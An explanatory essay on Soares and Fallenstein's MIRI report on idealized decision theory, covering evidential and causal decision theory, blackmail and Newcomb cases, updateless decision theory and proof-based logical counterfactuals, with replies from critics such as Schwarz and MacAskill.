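# Soares and Fallenstein's "Toward Idealized Decision Theory" and the case for logical counterfactuals

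## What does the report ask of a decision theory?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions, given its beliefs and preferences. The standard rule is to work out what would happen if the agent took each action, then pick the one with the best expected result. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein (2014) argue that nobody has yet said precisely what "would happen" means when others can predict or copy the agent. They criticize the two leading decision theories and argue that a newer one, Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, fixes some of their problems.

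MIRI released the report on 16 December 2014 as technical report 2014-7 and presented it, in a post titled *New report*, as the second of six papers motivating its research agenda. The first was about corrigibility, the problem of building a system that lets people correct it. MIRI listed the other four a week later in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). They deal with uncertainty about logical facts, agents that reason about their own improved successors, models of a world that contains the modeller, and the learning of human values. Soares and Fallenstein later condensed some of the report's material into *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015), a paper for AGI-15, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in Berlin in July 2015.

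### A definition, not a program

Soares and Fallenstein want an "idealized" decision theory, meaning a formal procedure that takes a description of an environment, an agent inside it and a set of preferences, and returns the best action available to that agent. They take the list of possible actions as given, though they think drawing it up may be hard too. They also assume that a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, can represent the preferences.

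Nobody could run such a procedure, but it only has to define "best available action." It may therefore assume complete knowledge of the environment and unlimited computation, even an oracle that determines whether any given program ever halts. Approximating the procedure on a real computer, which is itself part of the environment being described, is a separate problem. A real agent cannot predict what every program will output, including its own future choice, but this matters only for the approximation and is not an objection to the definition.

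Soares and Fallenstein use chess to illustrate this way of working in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), their overview of the whole agenda. They recall that Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mechanism could play chess, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described the game as a tree of moves that a player searches by backtracking, which showed what a perfect mechanical player would do. The full tree is far too large to build, but a programmer who understands it knows what a practical chess heuristic approximates. The analogy illustrates well why definitions that cannot be run are useful, but it is weaker grounds for optimism, because a chess player is outside the game board, while the report's difficulties begin with an agent that is part of the environment it reasons about.

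Soares and Fallenstein want a definition, rather than just building systems and testing them, because tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to test. They give the example of Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who in 2002 tried to evolve an oscillating circuit with a genetic algorithm. On a simulated circuit board, the algorithm would have found an oscillator. On real hardware, it turned the circuit tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A system more capable than its designers could meet, or create, even stranger situations, and they want a theoretical reason to expect it to make good decisions there.

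The radio shows how a search can exploit what its designers left out of their model. But Bird and Layzell's surprise came from the physics of the board, not from unclear counterfactuals, so the example doesn't show that a definition of the best action would have helped. The argument for the definition rests on the more modest claim that people who cannot say what a good decision is, even in theory, are probably not ready to build heuristics for finding one. Soares and Fallenstein concede that application has often come before theory in technology, but they hold that theory should come first where mistakes can kill people.

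Soares and Fallenstein also consider what to do if the problem proves too hard, or if smarter-than-human systems arrive first. The fallback is to have the system itself work out which decision theory people would have wanted if they had had more time to think. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls approaches of this kind indirectly normative. Soares and Fallenstein see two obstacles. First, people would have to trust the system to make that decision using whatever flawed procedure they had already given it. Second, the builders of even a stopgap procedure must specify which part of the physical machine counts as "the action" and what counts as an observation. Research would therefore still be needed, though the questions would be taken up in a different order.

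### The action that the agent does not take

A deterministic program in a deterministic world will output exactly one action. To rank the program's options, a decision procedure must work out what would happen if the program output something else, but a complete description of the world contains no such event. A statement of what would happen if something false were true is a *counterfactual*, and Soares and Fallenstein treat rival decision theories as different ways of constructing counterfactuals.

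The difficulty is easy to miss because most models place the agent outside its world. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), a later MIRI survey of the same subject, compares the usual agent to someone playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pictures, so the player can consider what any sequence of presses would produce. An agent that is part of its environment has no such function, because its choice is itself a fact about the environment.

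Both leading theories start from the same formula. The *expected utility* of an action *a* is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent does *a*:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(outcome if *a*) × U(outcome)

The weights have to depend on the action. For example, studying changes a student's chance of passing, so she would be wrong to reason that it is wasted effort whether she will pass or fail. The dispute is over how to interpret "if *a*".

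*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) evaluates actions using ordinary conditional probability, choosing the one with the highest expected utility given that the agent takes it. The probability of an outcome given an action *a* is P(outcome and *a*) divided by P(*a*). When the agent will certainly not do *a*, both numbers are zero and the fraction is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. If the agent knows that it will take the ten, the calculation of what it would gain by taking the five involves dividing zero by zero.

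One remedy is to rule out actions with zero probability. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) assumes that a predictor always leaves some probability on every choice, because the person might change slightly between inspection and decision. That is reasonable for real predictors, but it fails as a definition of the best action, as Soares and Fallenstein show with an example. Suppose that an agent will almost certainly take a poor action, and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. Every action now has positive probability. But conditional on taking the best action, the agent has a damaged processor and would give up a good deal for a reset, so EDT may rank the best action below the poor one. The conditional expected utility is defined, but it reflects what might have caused the action as well as what the action would bring about.

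Some philosophers, including Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn, hold that a person who is deliberating cannot rationally assign probabilities to her own options. Alan Hájek rejects that view in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, and would also take conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by the fraction. Neither position solves the idealized procedure's problem. Levi's restriction applies only to the person deliberating, whereas the procedure considers the agent from outside. Basic conditional probabilities may have values where the fraction has none, but something must still determine those values, and a complete description of a deterministic world does not. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes this dependence explicit. In that paper, an agent considering an action to which its own policy gives zero probability infers that it is in a universe other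 than the actual one. It then evaluates the action using a distribution over possible links between agents and environment, and the modeller must specify in advance which links are allowed.

### Cutting the arrows

In *causal decision theory* (CDT), "if *a*" is a question about the effects of doing *a*. An agent should choose the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, holding fixed whatever the action does not cause. The computer scientist Judea Pearl supplied the usual formal version, which uses a graph with a node for each relevant variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. To evaluate an action, one cuts every arrow leading into the action's node, sets the node to the chosen value and computes the effects along the remaining arrows. Pearl calls this an *intervention*. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes it with equations.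 One deletes the equation that determines the action and writes the chosen constant wherever the action appears in the others.

An intervention has a definite result even when the agent was certain to do something else, because the calculation never divides by the probability of the action. CDT therefore avoids the zero-over-zero problem if it has a graph. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that one can always get the graph. In an accurate physical model, the action is the joint behaviour of many transistors, so there is no single node to intervene on. A modeller can group the transistors into one node, but the model may then leave out things that matter, such as the chance that an action requiring more computation will overheat the machine.

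Their main objection would apply even with a perfect graph. It concerns *Newcomblike problems*, in which something relevant depends on a prediction or copy of the agent's choice but is not caused by the choice. The name comes from a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor foresaw that you would take only the opaque box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would take both. Your choice cannot change what is already in the boxes, so CDT recommends taking both for the extra $1,000. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box. For a predictor who is right 95 per cent of the time, the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an evidential expected utility of 950,000 for taking one box and 51,000 for taking both.

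Soares and Fallenstein prefer to make the point with a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two identical deterministic agents play once, without communicating, and each knows that the other is identical. The payoffs to either agent are these:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 1 |

No arrow runs from one agent's action to the other's, so an intervention on the first agent's action doesn't change the copy's probability *p* of cooperating. Cooperation is worth 2*p* + 0(1 − *p*), or 2*p*, and defection is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Defection is worth 1 more whatever *p* is, so an agent that follows CDT defects, its copy does the same, and each gets 1.

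The calculation gives weight to cases in which one agent cooperates and the other defects. These cases are impossible because two runs of the same deterministic algorithm on the same input cannot produce different outputs. Without them, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. "Toward Idealized Decision Theory" describes the two actions as logically connected, and CDT ignores every connection that is not causal.

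Perfect copies are rare, but the argument also works if the opponent matches the agent's action only most of the time. If it matches 90 per cent of the time, cooperation is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 and defection is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperation is worth more whenever the chance of a match exceeds 75 per cent. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an AI system could play such a game with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict it most of the time.

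EDT calculates these same sums, provided that both actions have positive probability. The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy is therefore evidence against CDT only. The argument against EDT has to rest on the undefined fractions, the cosmic rays, and a blackmail case in which EDT pays for good news.

Many decision theorists, including Allan Gibbard, William Harper, David Lewis and James Joyce, defend defection even against a perfect copy, so they do not accept this case as evidence against CDT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperating "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign that the other player cooperates but does not cause them to. When critics object that cooperators end up richer, defenders of CDT answer that people who fly business class are also richer, but buying the ticket did not make them rich. Defenders can also grant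 that it would be wise to become, beforehand, the kind of agent that cooperates with its copies, while maintaining that the act of cooperating is itself irrational.

Soares and Fallenstein agree that someone who could reprogram one of the agents after the copying, leaving the other untouched, should make it defect, but someone writing the algorithm that both agents will run should make it cooperate. CDT evaluates the agent's choice as if it reprogrammed only one machine, whereas they think the agent should reason as if it were determining the output of the shared algorithm. The second standard is plainly the useful one for a designer. Defenders of CDT dispute whether it is also the right standard for the agent itself at the moment of choice, and the conference paper offers no proof that it is. Soares and Fallenstein write there that it is "our view" that cooperating with yourself is better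 than defecting against yourself.

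## Do the blackmail cases show that causal and evidential decision theory fail?

Blackmail is harder for a defender of CDT to dismiss than a low score against a copy, which they can treat as bad luck in an odd game. Someone who knows which theory an agent follows can use that knowledge to take its money. Soares and Fallenstein give three such cases, each with a rich AI system and a researcher who has access to its source code. The researcher has a reputation for honesty, can predict perfectly how the system would respond to a simple demand, and wants $100 million.

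### Paying for good news

Evidential Blackmail is meant to show that EDT fails. The agent has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumours, and it assigns a 0.4 per cent chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. The researcher sends the message if and only if either there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. In the message, the researcher explains this rule and asks for the money, without revealing which case holds.

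Suppose that the message arrives. Given the rule, if the agent pays there is no scandal, and it loses $100 million. If it refuses there is a scandal, and it loses $150 million. EDT compares these two figures and pays. But the payment does nothing to prevent a scandal, which has either happened or not, so CDT refuses. The cost of being an agent that pays shows up in the expected losses before any message arrives:

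| | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent that would pay** | No message, loses $150 million | Message, loses $100 million | $100.2 million |
| **Agent that would refuse** | Message, loses $150 million | No message, loses nothing | $0.6 million |

Both agents lose the same $0.6 million, on average, to scandals. The first also hands the researcher an average of $99.6 million.

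David Lewis called this kind of behaviour "an irrational policy of managing the news". Ellery Eells argued in 1984 that self-knowledge usually prevents it. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A person's desire to smoke is already evidence of the lesion, so once she notices the desire, smoking gives her no further evidence of cancer. In Evidential Blackmail, however, the link between refusing and scandal comes from the researcher's rule for sending messages, so it holds however well the agent knows its own motives. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, retell the case with termites instead of a scandal, and note that EDT pays even if the agent knows beforehand that it will. The only exception is an agent that gives paying a probability of zero and so cannot evaluate that option at all.

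An evidential theorist could correctly answer that, among agents that receive the message, those that pay lose less. But before the message comes, an EDT agent that worked through the sums in the table would give up almost $99.6 million for a device that forced it to refuse. EDT therefore recommends paying once the message arrives, even though it would have recommended preventing that payment beforehand.

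### Choosing a policy

CDT has the same trouble in Counterfactual Blackmail. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost both the researcher and the agent at least $150 million. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and only a $100 million payment from the agent will stop it. The researcher will release the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

If the virus is already out, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so CDT and EDT agents both pay. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent that would refuse never faces the threat and loses nothing.

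Soares and Fallenstein's first repair is to evaluate policies instead of single actions. A *policy* assigns an action to each possible observation. Under *policy selection*, an agent picks the policy with the best expected result, then takes the action that policy assigns to what it actually observes. "Pay if the virus is out" leads to a loss of $100 million, while "refuse if the virus is out" leads to no virus. The agent selects the second policy and would stick to it even if it saw the virus. This agent is also called *updateless*, because it picks its policy before updating its beliefs on what it observes.

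The philosopher David Gauthier advocated choosing by overall policy in 1994, and Christopher Meacham, also a philosopher, proposed a similar procedure in 2010. Choosing by policy is also the first of the two ideas that Dai combined in updateless decision theory (UDT).

The repair doesn't require a perfect predictor. Suppose the researcher always blackmails agents that would pay, and mistakenly blackmails a fraction *q* of those that would refuse. If we take the loss from the virus to be exactly $150 million, a policy of paying costs $100 million and a policy of refusing costs an average of $150*q* million. Refusing is the better policy whenever *q* is below two thirds.

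Policy selection also fixes EDT's failure in the first case, because an agent choosing between the two rows of the table would refuse. Evidential Blackmail is therefore at least as strong an objection to waiting for the message before choosing as it is to evidential reasoning.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent loses nothing by selecting policies, because responding to each observation separately is itself a policy, which the agent can select whenever it is best. This is true of the agent's expected result at the outset, but not of every situation the agent may later face, such as when the researcher has blackmailed a refuser by mistake.

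### Why the agent would not fix itself

These problems might not matter if a capable agent that can rewrite its own code would notice that its decision theory was losing it money. Soares and Fallenstein test this idea with a timeline. At time 1, an agent that follows CDT can modify itself. At time 2, someone copies it. At time 3, each of the two agents can modify itself, and at time 4 they play the Prisoner's Dilemma.

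At time 1, CDT favours a modification that makes the agent cooperate, because the copy will inherit it and mutual cooperation gives the agent 2 instead of 1. At time 3, modifying one machine has no effect on the other, so CDT recommends against the same change. The agent's preferences are the same at both times, and the recommendations differ only because CDT holds the copy's behaviour fixed at time 3 but not at time 1.

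Soares and Fallenstein conclude that determining the best action requires a method of constructing counterfactuals, in addition to preferences and the rule of maximizing expected utility. They call the preferences and the method together the agent's *optimization target*. CDT's target changes over time, because a causal counterfactual constructed at time 3 holds fixed things that one constructed at time 1 lets vary. An agent that foresees this change has a reason to prevent it by modifying itself to choose, from then on, according to causal counterfactuals constructed at the time of the modification. It would then do well in Newcomblike problems that begin after the modification, but still do badly in those that had already begun.

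Anyone who holds the agent's original source code can create a problem of the second kind. In Retro Blackmail, the virus and the sums are as before, but the researcher already has the original code. The agent can modify itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, and the researcher takes this into account. The agent does best by committing itself to refuse, because the researcher would predict this from the original code and leave the agent alone.

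Under CDT, the agent should not make this commitment. The researcher's prediction depends on the original code, which the agent cannot now affect. If the researcher predicted that the agent would commit itself, no virus is coming and the commitment gains nothing. If the researcher predicted that it would not, the virus is coming and the commitment raises the loss from $100 million to $150 million. Policy selection doesn't help if the agent still judges policies by their causal effects, because its choice of policy cannot affect the original code either.

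An agent that is sure the virus is coming would even pay up to $50 million to stop somebody from installing the commitment as a patch. That is why Soares and Fallenstein say it might spend $49 million, since it would then lose $149 million in all instead of $150 million. For Retro Blackmail they propose a second repair, a *logical counterfactual*, which supposes that the algorithm itself has a different output and that the researcher's prediction therefore changes with it.

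CDT may itself favour refusal if the agent could be a simulation. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that nearly perfect prediction of a person would require simulating that person's thoughts. Someone facing Newcomb's boxes could not then tell whether they were the original or the simulation. A simulated person's choice does cause the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so CDT recommends taking one box. The argument extends to Retro Blackmail if the researcher predicts by running the agent's original code. Suppose the agent gives itself an even chance of being that run. Committing to refuse would save at least $100 million if it is the run and cost at most $50 million if it is not, so CDT favours the commitment. But this works only if the agent cannot tell the two situations apart and the simulated agent cares about the real one's money. It also fails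 if the researcher deduces the behaviour from the code without running it, which is more realistic for programs than for people.

### Is the change of advice a fault?

Some causal theorists accept the whole timeline and see nothing wrong with it. In *The Newcomb Problem*, Simon Burgess (2004) divides Newcomb's problem into two stages. You can influence the prediction until the predictor has gathered information about you, so during that first stage you should commit to taking one box. Afterwards, you should take both. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, James Joyce has also accepted in conversation that rational advice can change over time like this. On this view, the agent at time 3 has simply lost an opportunity that it had at time 1.

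Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes the same reply about blackmail. He thinks you should obviously pay if a single payment of $1 would save you from ruin, the blackmailer is a reliable but fallible predictor, and you will never be in such a situation again. He considers it irrelevant that refusers seldom get blackmailed, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He grants that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

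Yudkowsky and Soares try to break the tie with an argument from precommitment. If it is rational to bind yourself to an action in advance, they argue, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though you had. The predictor responds to the action rather than the commitment, and formal commitments take foresight and can cost money. They add that a theory is a poor candidate for the standard of rational choice if following it means abandoning it at the first opportunity.

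Schwarz questions the first step of this argument in a later post, *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022). An agent that has bound itself no longer decides anything when the moment comes, because it is carrying out a plan. So even if binding itself was wise, it doesn't follow that an agent that is still free should choose the same action. The logic seems right, but the point matters less for software, where the programmer writes the code in either case and the blackmailer reads that code.

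Schwarz also proposes that designers keep CDT and instead change what the agent wants. A proud agent that would rather share the blackmailer's ruin than submit will refuse, and blackmailers will avoid it. In Soares and Fallenstein's cases, the agent would have to value its pride at more than $50 million, the extra cost of refusing once the virus is out. This would work even in Retro Blackmail if the pride were in the original code. But the agent would not choose to become proud after the researcher had the code, for the same reason that it would reject the patch. The proposal also does not address Soares and Fallenstein's question, which is what is best for an agent with given preferences, including one that cares only about money.

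### Bomb

Policy selection also has a drawback, which William MacAskill (2019) illustrates in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* with a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and if you take Left you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will predict your actions again.

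CDT and EDT both recommend Right. A theory that combines policy selection with logical counterfactuals, such as UDT or the later functional decision theory (FDT), recommends Left, because agents who would take Left almost never find a bomb there. MacAskill objects that this violates *Guaranteed Payoffs*, his name for the principle that if you know exactly what each action will bring you, you should take the one that brings the most utility. He considers the principle one of the most basic constraints on a decision theory.

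Abram Demski, replying in the comments, evaluates the choice from before the prediction. A policy of taking Right costs $100 almost every time, while a policy of taking Left carries only a 10⁻²⁴ chance of death. Left is therefore better in expectation unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. On this view, objecting to Left because the bomb is there is like losing a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one and then calling the bet irrational. Demski holds that a decision problem must include an account of how agents come to face it, and that one should score their choices by expected utility over that whole process.

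Another commenter points out that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, you can adopt the policy of taking Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. The predictor will then foresee Left, a bomb will appear only by mistake, and policy selection gives the same answer as MacAskill. The conflict remains only if the simulation also saw a bomb. In that case you might be the simulation, and if you are, taking Left won't harm you. A person who cares only about herself, whichever of the two she is, would still take Right. UDT cannot represent her preferences, because its utility functions assign values to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". Someone building an AI system doesn't need to give it such preferences.

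Bomb has the same structure as Counterfactual Blackmail with a fallible researcher. Someone who refuses to pay after being blackmailed by mistake loses $150 million instead of $100 million, and the same argument defends both that refusal and taking Left. Bomb therefore shows a consequence of the reasoning for policy selection, not a mistake in it. Guaranteed Payoffs won't persuade anyone who already judges actions from before the prediction, since it assumes that only the present situation counts. But it is more plausible than most of the opposing premises, and if knowingly walking into a fire can count as "the best available action", the phrase is being used in a sense far from its ordinary one.

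### Better by which measure?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly that agents that refuse blackmail end up with more utility. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one counts. Agents that pay do better among those facing a demand, but refusers may do better over a whole life because they face fewer demands. He prefers to compare theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, however the problems arose. MacAskill finds several measures of how well an agent does in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, including the average over repeated trials and the utility an agent would get in possible worlds other than its own. Like those who defend defecting against a copy, he distinguishes the right act, which can be paying, from the right kind of agent to be, which is one that refuses.

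Any comparison of results also depends on the problems chosen, because one can invent a predictor that punishes the followers of any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. They argue that Newcomb's predictor is fair by this standard because she responds to what people do, not to the theory they follow. Schwarz answers that a causal theorist will not call Newcomb's problem fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control.

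His 2022 post adds a case called Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts $1 million in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Committed one-boxers leave with $1,000 and committed two-boxers with $1,001,000. Schwarz considers the two problems equally fair. By Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, only Newcomb's Revenge is unfair, because the demon rewards behaviour in a different problem. But they acknowledge a gap in their definition. A game that punishes anyone who acts as a copy of an FDT agent would counts as fair because it depends only on behaviour, yet FDT always loses it.

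Arvid Sjölander gives a more explicit measure in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. He imagines a policy-maker who can impose one decision theory on a whole population. He scores each theory by the expected utility of imposing it. In Newcomb's problem, let *x* be the small sum and *z* the large one. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor foresees two-boxing when the policy-maker imposes CDT instead of EDT. If agents have accurate beliefs and the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, CDT agents gain *x* from the extra box and lose an expected *z*Δ from the prediction, so CDT scores higher only if Δ < *x*/*z*.

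With the usual payoffs, *x*/*z* is one in a thousand, so EDT does better even if the theory only slightly influences the prediction. If the predictor relies only on facts such as age and education, which the imposed theory does not change, Δ is zero and CDT does better. Neal reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In the versions of Newcomb's problem that someone could stage today, the predictor would rely on statistical patterns, and he argues that taking both boxes is then rational.

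In the blackmail cases, which decision theory scores higher on Sjölander's measure depends on when the policy-maker installs it. Installing a theory before the researcher obtains the code changes what the researcher will predict, so a theory that refuses scores higher, even in Retro Blackmail. Installing it afterwards changes only the response, so a theory that pays scores higher. Programmers choose the theory before the researcher obtains the code, so by ordinary causal reasoning they should not build an agent that follows CDT if they expect others to read its code. They could write in a refusal for each kind of blackmail they think of, but they cannot foresee every Newcomblike problem. They therefore need a general rule that refuses in Retro Blackmail, and policy selection based on causal effects is not such a rule.

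## What is a logical counterfactual, and why did two attempts to define one fall short?

Soares and Fallenstein propose a logical counterfactual for Retro Blackmail, in which we suppose that the agent's algorithm gives a different output. Every copy of the agent would then act differently, and every accurate prediction of the agent would change too.

The output of a fixed algorithm on a fixed input is a mathematical fact, so supposing a different output is like supposing that 7 is not prime. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible supposition a *counterpossible*, and some counterpossibles seem to make sense. In their conference paper, Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the unproved claim that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The statement "if P equalled NP, the encryption that protects the Internet would fail" would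 still seem right even after somebody proved that P does not equal NP. But in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, which is called the *principle of explosion*, so P = NP, once refuted, would imply both that encryption would fail and that it would not. A theory of logical counterfactuals must therefore specify which consequences to accept.

### Choosing what a program returns

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program S that receives a string X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return another string. The physical world is a larger program that runs S. If S returned a different string on X, every program that calls S on X would receive that string and might continue differently. Dai also counts effects on programs that never call S but contain a routine logically related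 to it, such as a rewritten version that always gives the same output as S. S should return the string whose consequences, across all the programs covered by its preferences, have the highest expected utility.

In one of Dai's examples, an agent has $100 when a fair coin is tossed. On heads, the agent can give up its $100. On tails, a predictor pays the agent $10,000 if the agent would have given up the money on heads. With a perfect predictor, an agent that would give up the money ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that would refuse always ends up with $100. Dai's program gives up the money even after learning that the coin landed heads, because it still counts the run in which the coin landed tails.

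Eliezer Yudkowsky had been developing a similar theory. Within a week, he summarized it in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) as choosing as though you controlled the logical output of a computation. Soares and Fallenstein credit this insight to Yudkowsky and Wolfgang Spohn, working independently, in their technical report, but to Dai and Yudkowsky in their conference paper. Spohn presented his version in 2012 as a reason for causal decision theorists to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

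Updateless decision theory (UDT) combines logical counterfactuals with policy selection. Dai's post evaluates one output at a time, but Soares and Fallenstein's version chooses a whole policy. A program usually cannot deduce everything that would follow from its output, so Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow supplies reasonable beliefs about the consequences. Soares and Fallenstein discuss two ways of replacing that assumption with a definition.

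### A graph with a node for the algorithm

One way to define a logical counterfactual is to extend Pearl's causal graphs. The modeller adds a node for the agent's algorithm and draws arrows from it to everything the algorithm determines. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, arrows run from the new node to both players' actions. To evaluate a policy, the modeller sets the node to that policy, works out the effects along the arrows and computes the expected utility. Cooperation then has a higher expected utility than defection, 2 compared with 1.

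Nobody has said how to draw the graph from a description of the world, though the calculation is easy once the graph exists. CDT already needs a way to group many transistors into one action. Graphical UDT also needs a way to recognize which physical processes carry out the same algorithm, even if a copy is written in another programming language or deliberately disguised.

The idealized procedure may use an oracle to determine what two programs output, but matching outputs don't show whether the graph should have an arrow between them. If the agent in fact cooperates, its output matches those of both a copy and a program that cooperates with everybody. The graph should have an arrow to the copy but none to the unconditional cooperator.

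Finding exact copies of the agent's algorithm is also not enough. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent that does what the agent does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. A match is likely enough to make cooperation the better choice, but the calculation shows this only if the graph has arrows to the opponent's action from both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness. This opponent's program at least refers to the agent, whereas other algorithms may correlate with the agent's without referring to it, or may use a rough model of how the agent behaves. Changing the agent's node should presumably change these too, but there is no rule for how much.

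Such a rule would have to define how "changing" one mathematical fact "affects" another, which is what the graph was meant to explain. A graph is therefore a good way to record logical counterfactuals that one already has. The links that the modeller specifies in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* record them in this way, and they allow mutual cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma to be an equilibrium. But the modeller has then supplied the counterfactuals that Soares and Fallenstein want to define.

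### A search for proofs

The other attempt uses proofs instead of a graph. If the environment is a program, E(), that contains the agent's program, A(), one can ask what follows mathematically about E() from the assumption that A() returns a given policy. A proof of this kind has to trace the effects through every copy of the agent, however disguised, so nobody needs to find the copies first.

Vladimir Slepnev had published an agent of this kind in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010). It looks for proofs up to a maximum length, so an ordinary computer could run it. Soares and Fallenstein remove the limit and use Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to describe what programs do. Their algorithm works as follows:

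1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst, and the policies in some fixed order.
2. Start with the best outcome. For each policy in turn, check whether PA proves "if A() returns this policy, then E() returns this outcome".
3. Return the first policy for which there is a proof.
4. If there is none, go on to the next outcome and repeat.
5. If no outcome yields a proof, return the first policy on the list.

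In a simplified Retro Blackmail, where the agent has no chance to modify itself, the outcomes in millions of dollars are 0 for no blackmail, −100 for paying, and −150 for refusing after the virus is out. The algorithm first searches for a proof in PA that Pay leads to 0. It finds none, because an agent that pays gets blackmailed. It then tries Refuse. If A() returns Refuse, so does the instance of A() that the researcher examines, and the researcher leaves the agent alone. PA can prove this, so the algorithm returns Refuse.

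Checking whether a proof exists requires a halting oracle, which is acceptable in a definition. A more serious problem is that the algorithm needs a proof of one particular outcome. Against the opponent that matches 80 per cent of the time, neither action guarantees any outcome, so the algorithm would reach its last step and return whichever policy came first. Proofs may also be missing in a deterministic world if it contains other agents searching for proofs about what UDT will do.

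A different worry is that an agent can earn less by being the better predictor, as in a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev. A human and a UDT agent that can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The human has heard that UDT is a powerful predictor and expects the agent to foresee a 9 and write 1. So the human writes 9, and the agent writes 1.

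Commenters on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* compare this to Chicken, the game in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. A car with a rock on its accelerator would win because it would never swerve. The human would get the same result by showing the agent a 9 and leaving the room. If the human will write 9 whatever the agent is like, the agent's best reply is 1.

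The result is harder to accept if the human would ask for less when they expected resistance. An agent known to answer 9 with 2, leaving both with nothing, might then do better. Policy selection was supposed to let agents hold firm in this way, as it does in blackmail. But the UDT agent has simulated the human and can prove that the number is 9, so it treats the number as settled. Although it chooses its policy without updating on what it observes, it still relies on what it has computed.

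### The agent that always picks Low

The worst failure can occur without an opponent. Suppose that the policies High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and that the agent's program, A(), does nothing but return Low. Any definition of the best policy should choose High. But PA can prove that A() does not return Med, so by the principle of explosion it can also prove "if A() returns Med, then E() returns 3". If the search tries Med before High, it finds this proof and selects Med as the best policy.

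The same thing happens in Retro Blackmail if the agent is a program that always refuses. PA proves that this program does not pay, so it also proves that paying leads to 0. If Pay comes first on the list, the algorithm recommends paying.

UDT escapes this failure when the program it evaluates is UDT itself, which is possible because a program can refer to its own code. Soares and Fallenstein give the fuller argument in the conference paper. Suppose PA proves that UDT does not return some action *a*. Then PA also proves that *a* leads to the best outcome on the list, so the search must stop during its first pass and return either *a* or another action that PA proves leads to the best outcome. Assuming that PA proves nothing false, UDT cannot return *a*, so it returns the other action, which really does lead to the best outcome. If PA does not prove of any action that UDT won't take it, then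 no implications follow by explosion, and the search finds only genuine ones.

The technical report concludes that PA can never prove that UDT will reject a given policy. This is too strong, because it omits the case in which the search returns another action. If the search tries High first and finds the ordinary proof that High leads to 3, it stops there, and PA may be able to prove that it does not return Med. Such a proof does no harm, because the agent already gets the best outcome.

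Slepnev gave a simpler version of the reason in 2010. Most of the implications his agent proves have false premises, but the one it acts on has a true premise, because the agent makes it true by acting. He also warned that the method explains only counterfactuals about oneself, and that an agent using it to reason about another agent "will fail miserably".

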